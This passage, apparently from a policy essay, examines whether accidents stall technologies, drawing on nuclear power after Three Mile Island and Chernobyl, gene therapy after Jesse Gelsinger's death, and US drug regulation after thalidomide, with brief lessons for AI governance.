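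French costs also rose much less. A chart in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the American Enterprise Institute's edition of Pielke's article, shows costs rising sharply for American reactors that were under construction in 1979, while French costs rose modestly. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, and the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper describes the United States as an outlier. Costs fell continuously in South Korea, which imported proven foreign designs and had one utility build and run all its reactors.

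Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study ignores problems with the French data. They also criticise its use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. This omission is serious because some plants took fifteen years to build. But including interest would presumably make the slow American plants look even more expensive compared with the faster French ones.

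France shows that a distant accident does not have to stop a technology when a government is determined to have it and the industry can build it at a reasonable price. It is a less useful guide to what happens after an accident at home, because France never had one on the scale of Three Mile Island. France also began building no new reactors between 1991 and 2007, mainly because nuclear power already supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. The next one, Flamanville 3, ran far over budget and years behind schedule. French engineers had gone a long time without practice, and the problems were not caused by a French accident or a hostile government.

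### What the slowdown cost

A country that builds fewer reactors usually burns more coal and gas, and the air pollution kills people. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council estimate that if coal plants had replaced all 104 American reactors in 2005, the extra pollution would have caused thousands of early deaths a year.

Using satellite measurements, Makarin's team found that particle pollution in the nearest city fell by more than 15% after a nuclear plant opened. From this, they estimated that the cleaner air from each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying this by the 389 missing reactors gives a worldwide total of roughly 318 million years of life lost since 1986, including 141 million in the United States.

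The team warn readers not to take the number literally. Their pollution data begin in 2001, and they assume that the missing plants would have stood in places at least as populated as the existing ones. The multiplication also probably counts some of the benefit more than once, because the estimate of 816,000 is for a whole site, while the 389 are individual reactors and many sites have two or more.

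Even if Chernobyl prevented only a few reactors, the air pollution that followed may have killed more people than the radiation did. If 4,000 people eventually die because of the radiation and each loses 50 years, they will lose 200,000 years of life in total. Just 1% of the draft's estimate is about 3.2 million years, or 16 times as many.

Fukushima provides clearer evidence because governments closed reactors that were already running, so nobody has to guess whether they would have been built. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan took its other reactors out of service and burned more imported gas and coal. Germany soon shut about half of its nuclear plants. Makarin's team report that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha put the cost of the German closures at three to eight billion euros a year, largely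 from extra air pollution. This estimate is easier to trust than the global one because the plants already existed.

### What safety gained

We have to weigh these losses against the accidents that did not happen. Makarin's team could not estimate the value of avoiding them, because meltdowns are too rare and their harm varies too much. Some of the safety improvements were plainly worth having. Engineers studied and upgraded every remaining reactor of the Chernobyl type, and governments promised to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Koomey and Hultman accept that US regulators may sometimes have gone too far after Three Mile Island, but insist that some tightening was justified.

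The American industry also began to inspect itself. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff into its members' plants and reports what they find to the companies' executives. Every utility had reason to care about the others' plants, since another meltdown could have closed them all. American reactors later became more reliable and produced more electricity, which partly made up for the reactors that were never built. Inspections may have contributed, but so did the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s, which gave owners more reason to keep their plants running.

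The halt in construction also reduced safety, because countries without new plants kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Makarin's team found that older reactors have more accidents, and that predicted risk rose faster in democracies than elsewhere after Chernobyl. They cite estimates of 3 to 60 core-damage accidents per 100 million years of operation for newer designs, against about 1,000 for older ones. Rules that make new plants very hard to build can therefore increase the risk to the public by keeping older plants in use.

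For these reasons it is hard to say whether regulators overreacted to Three Mile Island. A rule that prevented one accident like Chernobyl in a densely populated part of Pennsylvania would have justified long delays, but one that made crews pour the same concrete twice and led the utility to return to coal probably did not. The NRC's requirements included some of both kinds, and nobody has worked out whether they did more good than harm overall.

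### The restart at Three Mile Island

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Unit 1, reopened in 1985 and ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it even though its licence lasted until 2034. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the general reasons for American reactor closures.

In 2024 Constellation Energy announced that it would restart Three Mile Island's Unit 1 and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* treats the 1979 accident as the start of America's turn away from nuclear energy. But the history of Unit 1 fits the economic explanation at least as well. It ran for decades beside the damaged reactor, closed when its electricity was hard to sell at a profit, and found a buyer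 for its power once demand started growing again.

Building new reactors has proved much harder than reopening an old one. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee opened in 2016, 43 years after construction began. The Vogtle plant in Georgia added two reactors in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Two similar reactors in South Carolina were so far over budget that their owners abandoned them in 2017. These projects struggled because the United States had lost most of its reactor suppliers and experienced workers during the long halt in construction. Public fear of nuclear power had little to do with these failures, so a long halt can continue to delay a technology after the reasons for the halt have gone.

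### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about weapons, arms races or international treaties, and only a fairly new group looks at safety rules for power stations. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software with many uses, that it changes quickly, and that private companies dominate it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful despite these differences, for instance by showing that a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI.

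Some differences suggest that AI would recover from an accident faster than nuclear power did. A reactor takes several years to build, and new rules can force its owner to tear out finished work. Developers train an AI model in months, so a rule change would waste less of what they had spent, though expensive data centres could still stand idle. Coal plants could also supply the same electricity, which gave customers less reason to fight for reactors. Patients would have more reason to fight for AI if they knew it would lead to a drug with no substitute.

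American utilities could not have prevented Chernobyl, and their reactors were of a different and safer design, but they still suffered from the public's alarm. AI companies may depend on one another in the same way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the shared damage from an "AI Three Mile Island" makes safety a collective problem. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses from its delay and remains exposed to everyone else's accidents. The nuclear evidence suggests that fear of a backlash is a better reason for AI companies to inspect one another, as the utilities did through INPO, than to slow down individually.

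## Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Gene therapy had not clearly cured anyone by then, whereas nuclear power stations were already supplying electricity when the reactor at Three Mile Island melted. Gelsinger's case is closer than nuclear power to what people fear for AI, because the backlash was against a branch of medicine. According to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished 22 years later, the case "hobbled" the field for years.

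### How gene therapy works

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting working DNA into a patient's cells. DNA does not enter cells easily by itself, so researchers need a carrier, called a vector. Viruses make good vectors because they naturally enter cells. Researchers remove some of the virus's genes so that it cannot multiply, and add the human gene that the patient lacks.

*Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors* distinguishes two methods of gene therapy. Doctors can put the vector directly into the body, or they can take cells out, alter them in a laboratory and return them. In 1990 a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency received her own altered blood cells. The cells made the enzyme she lacked, but she still had to take the usual medication.

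The viruses used in gene therapy differ in their safety and in how long the delivered gene lasts. Adenoviruses, which cause colds, provoke the immune system, and the gene they carry stays separate from the cell's DNA, so it can disappear as cells divide. Retroviruses insert the gene permanently into the cell's DNA, but they may insert it in a dangerous place. Many later treatments use adeno-associated virus (AAV), a much smaller virus that usually causes a milder immune reaction.

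### The Pennsylvania trial

Gelsinger had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme that helps the liver dispose of ammonia, a poisonous waste product of protein. Without a liver transplant, only about half of children born with OTC deficiency live to age five. Gelsinger had a milder form because some of his cells carried a normal gene. He controlled it imperfectly with a low-protein diet and drugs, and in December 1998 he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator. In *The Gelsinger Case*, Steinbrook quotes Gelsinger's father, who recalled that Jesse knew he might die and hoped to help doctors save sick babies.

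Gelsinger could not expect to benefit from the trial, a Phase I study, which tests whether a treatment is safe. The researchers had chosen adults with mild disease because they thought the parents of a dying newborn could not consent freely. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the federal panel that reviewed such experiments, approved the plan in 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Some members had questioned both the choice of volunteers and the proposal to infuse the virus directly into the liver's blood supply.

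The team gave six groups of volunteers increasing doses of an adenovirus carrying the OTC gene. On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger received the highest dose, 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, or about 38 trillion in all. Some 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced. Inflammation spread through his body, clots formed in his blood vessels and his organs failed. He died 98 hours after the infusion.

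In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, Wilson (2009), who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and sponsored the trial, explained why his team had thought the dose was safe. An early version of the vector had caused fatal liver damage in monkeys, but at a dose 17 times higher. The team had since deleted more of the virus's genes, which made it less toxic in mice, so they believed the margin of safety was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. But Gelsinger's immune system probably reacted to the virus's protein shell, which the deletions had not changed. A 19-year-old woman who received the same dose had only a fever and other temporary symptoms, and Wilson still could not explain the difference ten years later.

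### What the investigators found

Federal investigators concluded that Gelsinger should not have received the infusion, because his liver was working too poorly that day to meet the trial's entry requirements. Wilson replies that Gelsinger's ammonia level had fluctuated around the permitted limit, as is usual in this disease, and that the protocol did not specify when the level had to be below it.

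The researchers had also failed to report warning signs. According to *Penn Settles Gene Therapy Suit*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, found that four earlier volunteers had suffered serious reactions. Under rules the university had accepted, the team should have stopped the trial and told the FDA immediately. The team also did not promptly tell the FDA that more monkeys had died in experiments for a separate trial of gene therapy for liver cancer. The consent form warned that liver inflammation could be life-threatening, but it did not mention the monkey deaths or the other volunteers' serious reactions.

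One sentence in the consent form disclosed that Wilson, the university and a company called Genovo had a financial interest in the trial's success, but it did not say how large that interest was. Wilson had helped found Genovo, which had the rights to market his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. He and his family held 30% of its stock. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson's share of the deal was worth about $13.5 million on paper. He denied that money had influenced any clinical decision, but by 2009 he accepted that he could never convincingly rule it out.

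This trial was slow in one sense, whereas in the backlash argument, accidents come from haste. The team took almost two and a half years to treat 18 people and reviewed the results after each group. Wilson blames a shortage of staff. At most seven people checked compliance for up to seven experimental treatments at once, and a single nurse might oversee three trials. The institute had taken on more work than it could supervise, which may be a better description of recklessness in an AI company than speed alone. If the researchers had stopped when the FDA thought they should, Gelsinger would not have received the virus that September, although the FDA might have let the trial resume later.

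### The response

In January 2000 the FDA shut down every clinical trial at Wilson's institute. The university ended the institute's human studies that May and closed it in 2002. Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled two months later. In 2005 the university and a participating children's hospital in Washington each paid just over $500,000 to settle federal claims that they had made false statements about the study, without admitting wrongdoing. The terms barred Wilson from sponsoring an FDA-regulated trial for another five years, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). He had already stopped working with human volunteers in January 2000, so one of the field's leading researchers did little or no clinical work for a decade.

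Regulators did not shut down the whole field. In early 2000, researchers were using adenoviruses in about a quarter of the 372 gene therapy trials registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The advisory committee reviewed the safety data and recommended that these trials continue with greater caution. The government increased inspections, tightened monitoring and set up a new office to protect research volunteers. In 2004 it opened a public database of gene therapy trials, where researchers could also report harmful side effects.

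There was good reason for the reporting rules, so this part of the response is hard to call an overreaction. After officials reminded researchers of their obligations, the NIH received nearly 700 reports of serious adverse events, including deaths that had occurred before Gelsinger's. In one trial, three of the first six participants had died. All three had terminal cancer, so the treatment may not have killed them, but regulators cannot recognise a dangerous vector if researchers don't report deaths.

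Other parts may have done more harm than good. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *For Gelsingers closure is finally at hand* (2000) quotes Dusty Miller, a researcher in Seattle, who predicted that the new regulations might improve safety but could also make it impossible to develop new treatments for genetic diseases. Steinbrook cites legal scholars who expected lawsuits to make ethics boards more legalistic without benefiting volunteers or science.

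### How long was the delay?

The *Journal of Gene Medicine* keeps a worldwide database of gene therapy trials. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989-2004* (Edelstein, 2004) describes an "ever-growing number" of trials in the 1990s. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) reports that the yearly number peaked at 117 in 1999 and at 120 in 2008, then fell until 2012 before rising to 163 in 2015. By this measure, the field took about nine years to return to its 1999 level.

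The fall itself was fairly small. Hanna's team counted 2,335 trials up to the end of 2015, of which 521 began between 2012 and 2015, so 1,814 began before 2012. Suppose that the yearly number had risen in a straight line from 1 in 1989 to 117 in 1999. About 649 trials would then have begun by the end of 1999, which leaves

(1,814 − 649) ÷ 12 ≈ 97 trials a year

from 2000 to 2011, or about a sixth fewer than in 1999. If the early growth was slower than this, as is common with new technologies, the later average was higher. Gene therapy therefore stalled without collapsing, and what it mainly lost was any further growth that would have occurred without the setbacks.

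Hanna's team attribute the dips to published reports of harmful side effects. That seems reasonable for the years just after 1999, but the dip after 2008 also coincided with a global financial crisis. Investors' reaction is harder to trace because, although shares in the company that agreed to buy Genovo soon lost much of their value, technology shares in general also fell when the dot-com bubble burst. Hanna and colleagues think investors became more enthusiastic after the first European approval in 2012.

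| Milestone | Year | Years after Gelsinger's death |
|---|---|---|
| French doctors report the first clear success in an inherited disease | 2000 | 1 |
| China approves a gene therapy for cancer, which uses an adenovirus | 2003 | 4 |
| Yearly number of trials reaches a new peak | 2008 | 9 |
| First European Union approval: Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism | 2012 | 13 |
| First US approval: Imlygic, a modified virus that attacks skin cancer | 2015 | 16 |
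| Researchers propose a new gene therapy trial for OTC deficiency | 2016 | 17 |
| First US approval for an inherited disease: Luxturna, for a form of blindness | 2017 | 18 |

Medicines normally take many years to develop, so we can't treat the last column as the delay that the accident caused. Earlier approval would not always have helped many patients either. Glybera cost about €1.1 million per patient, and the French health authority declined to recommend it because its clinical benefit was insufficient.

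The gap is most striking for Gelsinger's own disease, OTC deficiency. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nature editorial* (2016) describes the trial proposed that year as the first new gene therapy trial for the disease. By 2021 it had treated 11 people without serious safety problems, though it had not helped all of them. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *First patient treated with groundbreaking gene therapy trial* (2025) reports that doctors in London gave a different experimental gene therapy to a baby with the disease. About 15 people in Britain are diagnosed with OTC deficiency each year, or roughly 255 over the 17-year gap. Some of them might have benefited from an earlier treatment if it had worked.

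### The early vectors did not work

In 1995, four years before Gelsinger died, an NIH review found shortcomings in every available vector. The Pennsylvania trial confirmed how serious they were. The treatment had restored much of the missing enzyme activity in mice, but *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports that the virus reached only about 1% of liver cells in the human volunteers. Even in mice, the effect of the first version had lasted at most about a month. A second dose would probably have been useless, because the first would have primed the patient's immune system to destroy the virus.

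This vector would not have become a treatment for OTC deficiency even if Gelsinger had survived. His father believed the treatment was working and defended the researchers for weeks, until he learned at a public meeting in December 1999 that it had never worked in humans. By contrast, the reactors that American utilities did not build would have used a technology that already worked, so it is easier to say what people lost.

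### The leukaemia cases

A separate setback came in France, where doctors treated children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency. The condition, often called "bubble baby" disease, leaves a child with almost no defence against infection. The doctors removed blood stem cells, used a retrovirus to insert a working gene, and returned the cells. The children gained working immune systems, but in August 2002 one developed an illness resembling leukaemia, and a second case soon followed.

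*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that in January 2003 the FDA stopped all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. The FDA eased the ban that April. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, five patients in the immune-deficiency trials eventually developed leukaemia and one died of it. The added gene had inserted at *LMO2*, which can cause cancer if it becomes too active.

Gelsinger died because his immune system attacked an adenovirus, whereas the children in the French trial fell ill because a retrovirus had altered their DNA. Better record-keeping in Philadelphia would not have prevented the leukaemias, so some of the slump in trials after 2002 must be due to a danger that even a very careful researcher would have faced. The French treatment, unlike the Pennsylvania one, worked, and the children who received it had few alternatives. This may help explain why the American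 ban lasted only three months, although the FDA halted some trials again in 2005 after another boy developed cancer.

Gelsinger's death may have delayed gene therapy as a whole by a few years, and treatments for liver disorders by rather longer. This is only a guess, because the trial counts don't distinguish the effect of his death from the effects of the leukaemias or the poor vectors.

### Did the setback lead to better treatments?

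A more hopeful interpretation is that the setback pushed researchers towards safer vectors. The best example is Wilson, who said in his statement on the 2005 settlement that he had spent the previous few years discovering and designing new vectors. His laboratory identified several types of AAV, including AAV9, which delivers the gene in Zolgensma, approved by the FDA in 2019 to treat the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. SCGE's *Clinical Study of DTX301 AAV-Mediated Gene Transfer for Ornithine Transcarbamylase (OTC) Deficiency* describes the newer American trial for OTC deficiency, which also uses an AAV vector.

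But researchers already had reasons to look for a better vector. The NIH review had urged caution about vectors in 1995, and other laboratories were working on AAV before Gelsinger died. Wilson's team would presumably have noticed that their virus reached only 1% of liver cells. They could also have learned a good deal, without anybody dying, from the earlier volunteers' liver reactions.

Researchers also kept using adenoviruses. Hanna's team counted 517 trials that had used them by the end of 2015, compared with 155 for AAV. Since about 90 of the trials registered with the NIH in early 2000 used adenoviruses, researchers must have started hundreds more after Gelsinger's death. His death discouraged work on adenoviruses for the liver, according to *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy*. But scientists who persisted removed all of the viral genes, which made the vector less toxic and left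 room for a much larger human gene. The backlash may therefore have slowed one promising line of research while encouraging another, and it seems to have changed Wilson's career more than the field.

### Deaths and tumours in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the FDA had approved about a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases, so later accidents affected a field that already had successes. BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* describes a standoff between the FDA and Sarepta Therapeutics in 2025. Two patients who could no longer walk had died after receiving Elevidys, Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed, and about a week later the FDA let it resume treating boys who could still walk.

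Later in 2025 a patient died in a trial of Intellia Therapeutics' gene-editing treatment for a heart disease. The FDA had already put the trial on hold. But another Intellia treatment, for a rare disorder that causes swelling, later succeeded in a late-stage trial. In 2000, by comparison, the FDA had shut down all the clinical trials at Wilson's institute, including those for other diseases. That difference may reflect the evidence of misconduct in Philadelphia as much as any change in attitude.

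In May 2025, between the first and second Elevidys deaths, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had made a gene-editing treatment for a single baby in a few months. Like Gelsinger, the baby had an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The doctors delivered the treatment in tiny particles of fat instead of a virus, and it appeared safe and effective. The Elevidys deaths did not turn the FDA against personalised treatments, and it later published a plan for how companies could test them.

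Regulators were stricter with Regenxbio. In January 2026 the FDA stopped the company's trials of two similar treatments for rare inherited childhood diseases. Fierce Biotech's *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling* reports that doctors had found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received one of them four years earlier. The child had no symptoms. Part of the AAV vector had inserted itself into the tumour's DNA, and a gene linked to cancer was overactive, but nobody had established that the treatment caused the tumour. REGENXBIO (2026) objected that none of the 32 patients who had received the other treatment, for Hunter syndrome, had developed a tumour, and that boys with the disease would decline while they waited.

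The FDA rejected the Hunter syndrome treatment in February. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Regenxbio's gene therapy in Hunter syndrome, leaving CEO 'concerned'* reports that the agency criticised the trial's design and its laboratory measure of success, and did not cite the tumour as a reason. The accident therefore does not explain the whole delay. Alvarado (2026), in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, reports that investigators had found masses on the spines of five treated patients, and that the FDA put the programme on hold for a second time. A mass is not necessarily cancer, but these findings made the FDA's caution in January look more reasonable by August.

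Similar concerns have arisen about Zolgensma. McKenzie (2026), in *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, describes patient advocates' alarm as families learned of the reports from their doctors. Doctors have treated thousands of children with Zolgensma, and some would have developed tumours anyway, so nine reports do not show that the treatment causes cancer. But both Zolgensma and Regenxbio's treatments use AAV9, one of the vectors from Wilson's laboratory. Most patients given AAV have not had the kind of reaction that killed Gelsinger, but AAV may carry a risk that takes years to appear.

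Some researchers still fail to disclose deaths promptly. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai received an experimental gene-editing treatment and died within days. Gesund.at's *Gentherapie im Fokus* (2026) reports that journalists at Science and Retraction Watch brought her death to public attention more than a year later. A boy in a Chinese trial for Duchenne muscular dystrophy died in August 2025. According to Mail.ru's *Еще один ребенок умер после генного редактирования в Китае*, the company running the trial disclosed his death only after an investigation by the news outlet STAT.

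Investors still react sharply. Regenxbio's shares fell 32% in early trading after the first hold. But shares in gene therapy companies rose on the news that Vinay Prasad, the FDA official responsible for gene therapies, was leaving. He had overseen several unexpected decisions against new treatments, so investors seem to have worried about regulators as well as accidents. Sales are another concern. Many gene therapies cost more than a million dollars, and BioMarin withdrew its haemophilia treatment because too few patients were using it.

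Accidents in 2025 and 2026 delayed particular treatments, but gene therapy had many more defenders than in 2000. Families could point to children who were alive because of it, and companies had products to sell. If a serious AI accident happens before AI has produced a cure that patients depend on, medical AI may have as few defenders as gene therapy had when Gelsinger died.

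## Thalidomide and the US drug law of 1962

Thalidomide injured thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States, where the drug never went on general sale. Congress still responded with a law that made new medicines harder to approve. For decades afterwards, American patients often waited longer for new drugs than patients in Britain, where thalidomide had been on sale.

### How the drug reached Europe but not America

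The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill. According to Warsh (2018), the drug seemed so harmless that customers could buy it without a prescription, and many women took it for severe morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in dozens of countries.

Before thalidomide went on sale, a Grünenthal employee took samples home to his pregnant wife. On Christmas Day 1956 she gave birth to a girl without ears, an early sign of the drug's danger. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how the danger then went unnoticed for four years. A single birth defect can have many causes, so doctors had little reason to suspect a pill until they saw clusters of similar cases. In late 1961 researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies whose hands and feet grew directly from their shoulders and hips.

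The American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, had applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960. The application looked routine, so the agency gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey. A 1938 law already required companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, and Kelsey, quoted in The Independent, recalled that if officials forgot the deadline, the drug "automatically became approved".

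Kelsey objected to the application. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the application relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data and claimed that no dose of thalidomide was lethal. Her husband, a pharmacologist, thought this could not be true of any substance. She rejected a second set of studies as well. Early in 1961 she read a report in the *British Medical Journal* of nerve damage in the hands and feet of long-term users. European pharmacies were already restricting the drug for this reason, but according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) the news took months to reach the FDA. Kelsey did not yet know about the birth defects, and was still asking for better evidence when reports of them appeared from Germany and Australia.

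The existing rules therefore worked, but only just, since a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. They also let Merrell give the drug to American doctors for trials with very little supervision, and some of the doctors' patients were pregnant.

### A law written for a different problem

Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) summarises the complaint that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs, exaggerated what the variants could do and charged high prices for them. The resulting bill might well have failed without thalidomide. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says that the near disaster helped to pass a bill already pending.

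The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to prove in controlled studies that a new drug worked, in addition to proving it was safe. They also ended automatic approval, so the FDA could take as long as it wanted to review a drug. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to submit its animal results and a plan for the trial, and researchers generally had to obtain the participants' consent. The FDA could also stop a trial it considered unsafe, a power it later used against the gene therapy researchers in Pennsylvania.

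Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, claim that the new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. They are right about proof of efficacy, since thalidomide did help people sleep and could have passed such a test. But the claim is too strong for the rest of the law. Ending automatic approval meant that an official's missed deadline could no longer let a dangerous drug onto the market, and the rules on trials dealt with the careless way Merrell had handed out its pills.

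The costly efficacy requirement came from Kefauver's campaign against useless and overpriced drugs. His was the kind of bill that some campaigners now want "on the shelf" before an AI disaster. An AI accident could likewise lead to a law about legislators' existing concerns, with only some provisions addressing the accident's cause.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much the amendments harmed patients. He focused on new chemical entities, drugs with a single active compound that had never been marketed before, because these include nearly all the important advances. Most other new drugs combined existing compounds.

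| Average number per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

A fall after 1962 does not show that the law caused it, so Peltzman built a model of how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect the market to grow, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number that already exist:

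new drugs in a year = *k* × (drugs wanted − drugs already available).

He estimated the number wanted from prescription sales and spending on doctors about two years earlier. Fitting the model to the years 1948 to 1962 gave a *k* of about 0.67, so companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. He then put the later figures for both into the same equation, which predicted an average of 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962. The actual average was 16. The difference of 25 a year over eight years comes to about 200 missing drugs.

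To put a price on them, he used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for something and what they did pay. He estimated it from the prices and market shares of new drugs. At the size of the 1970 market, one year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. Drugs can be useful for many years, so he treated the loss as permanent and discounted future losses at 10% a year:

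($51.9 million − $9.9 million) ÷ 0.10 = $420 million.

This was the loss from each year the law remained in force, before subtracting the money saved on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a typical new drug would have dropped as doctors learned the truth. But new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3% of their markets a year after launch and the same share three years later. He concluded that the savings were trivial. His final estimate was a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent each year on prescription drugs.

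The calculation leaves out drug safety, so it excludes any benefit from preventing another thalidomide. Peltzman also warned that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He examined these in separate work and thought they made the law look worse. But people who hope that AI will cure cancer care most about exceptional drugs, and a figure based on average drugs is little help in estimating how many patients died waiting for exceptional ones.

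### Was the law responsible for the decline?

The number of new chemical entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, a drop that the four-year averages hide. If 27 was the normal level, the estimated loss is about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. Peltzman replies that his model accounts for the earlier fall and predicts a recovery. This gives his view some support, but he estimated the model from only 15 years of data and projected it eight years ahead.

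Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that the model includes the demand for drugs but ignores how hard they are to discover, so anything else that changed after 1962 looks like an effect of the law. The successes of the 1950s, such as antibiotics and tranquillisers, may have used up the easier discoveries. Advances in toxicology also made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests even without the law.

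Thalidomide itself may have made doctors warier of prescribing new drugs and companies warier of selling them. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that fewer adventurous drugs would have gone into testing even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". We should subtract this effect when judging the law, but include it when testing the backlash argument, because fear among doctors and companies is part of the reaction to an accident.

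Grabowski and colleagues used Britain for comparison. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. If drugs were simply getting harder to find, British companies should have had the same trouble. The table shows how many new chemical entities each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million 1963 dollars of research spending.

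| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. British productivity then fell faster than American productivity in the early 1970s, when Britain introduced its own efficacy rules. Even assuming that regulation caused none of the British decline before 1971, the team estimated that the American amendments had roughly doubled the cost of producing a new drug, accounting for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

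They chose their assumptions to make the law's effect look small. American regulation probably caused some of the British decline too, since British companies also wanted to sell in America and had to meet its rules. The comparison includes only two years before the law, but it is still better evidence than a projection from one country. Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law, while the comparison suggests that the law caused a large part of it, though probably not all.

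### The drug lag

Some drugs reached Americans late. Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first. The delay between a drug's arrival in one country and its later arrival in another became known as the drug lag.

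The lag was especially large for heart and circulation drugs. Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* claims that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. High blood pressure causes strokes, and patients who could not tolerate the older drugs may have gone without effective treatment.

Estimates of the deaths are less reliable than the counts of drugs. Econlib cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they took more dangerous sedatives instead of nitrazepam, a sleeping pill already available in Britain. The estimate depends on how many of those people would have switched to nitrazepam, and on whether those who overdosed deliberately would have used another method. The regulators' hesitation is also understandable, because Merrell had promoted thalidomide as a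 remarkably safe sleeping pill.

The lag lasted well beyond the first decade. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain introduced 114 drugs before the United States did, while the United States was first with 41. On average, Britain led by about five years on the drugs it introduced first, and the United States led by about two and a half years on those it introduced first. Cancer drugs reached Britain 2.9 years sooner on average, compared with only 0.8 years for drugs for infections. The lag was no shorter in the second half of the period than in the first.

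By then Britain had required proof of efficacy for years, so the requirement alone cannot explain why America was slower. British officials may have accepted weaker evidence, but slow American reviews were also a problem. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the FDA's average time to approve a new chemical entity rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. They also note that Britain relied more on outside medical experts and on monitoring drugs after they went on sale.

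### Did the missing drugs work?

Patients lost little if most of the missing drugs were useless. In 1974 the head of the FDA argued that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues were unconvinced, because most lists of important drugs compiled by academics showed a decline. New chemical entities introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced between 1967 and 1971. The share should have fallen much less if the law had removed only drugs that doctors rarely prescribed.

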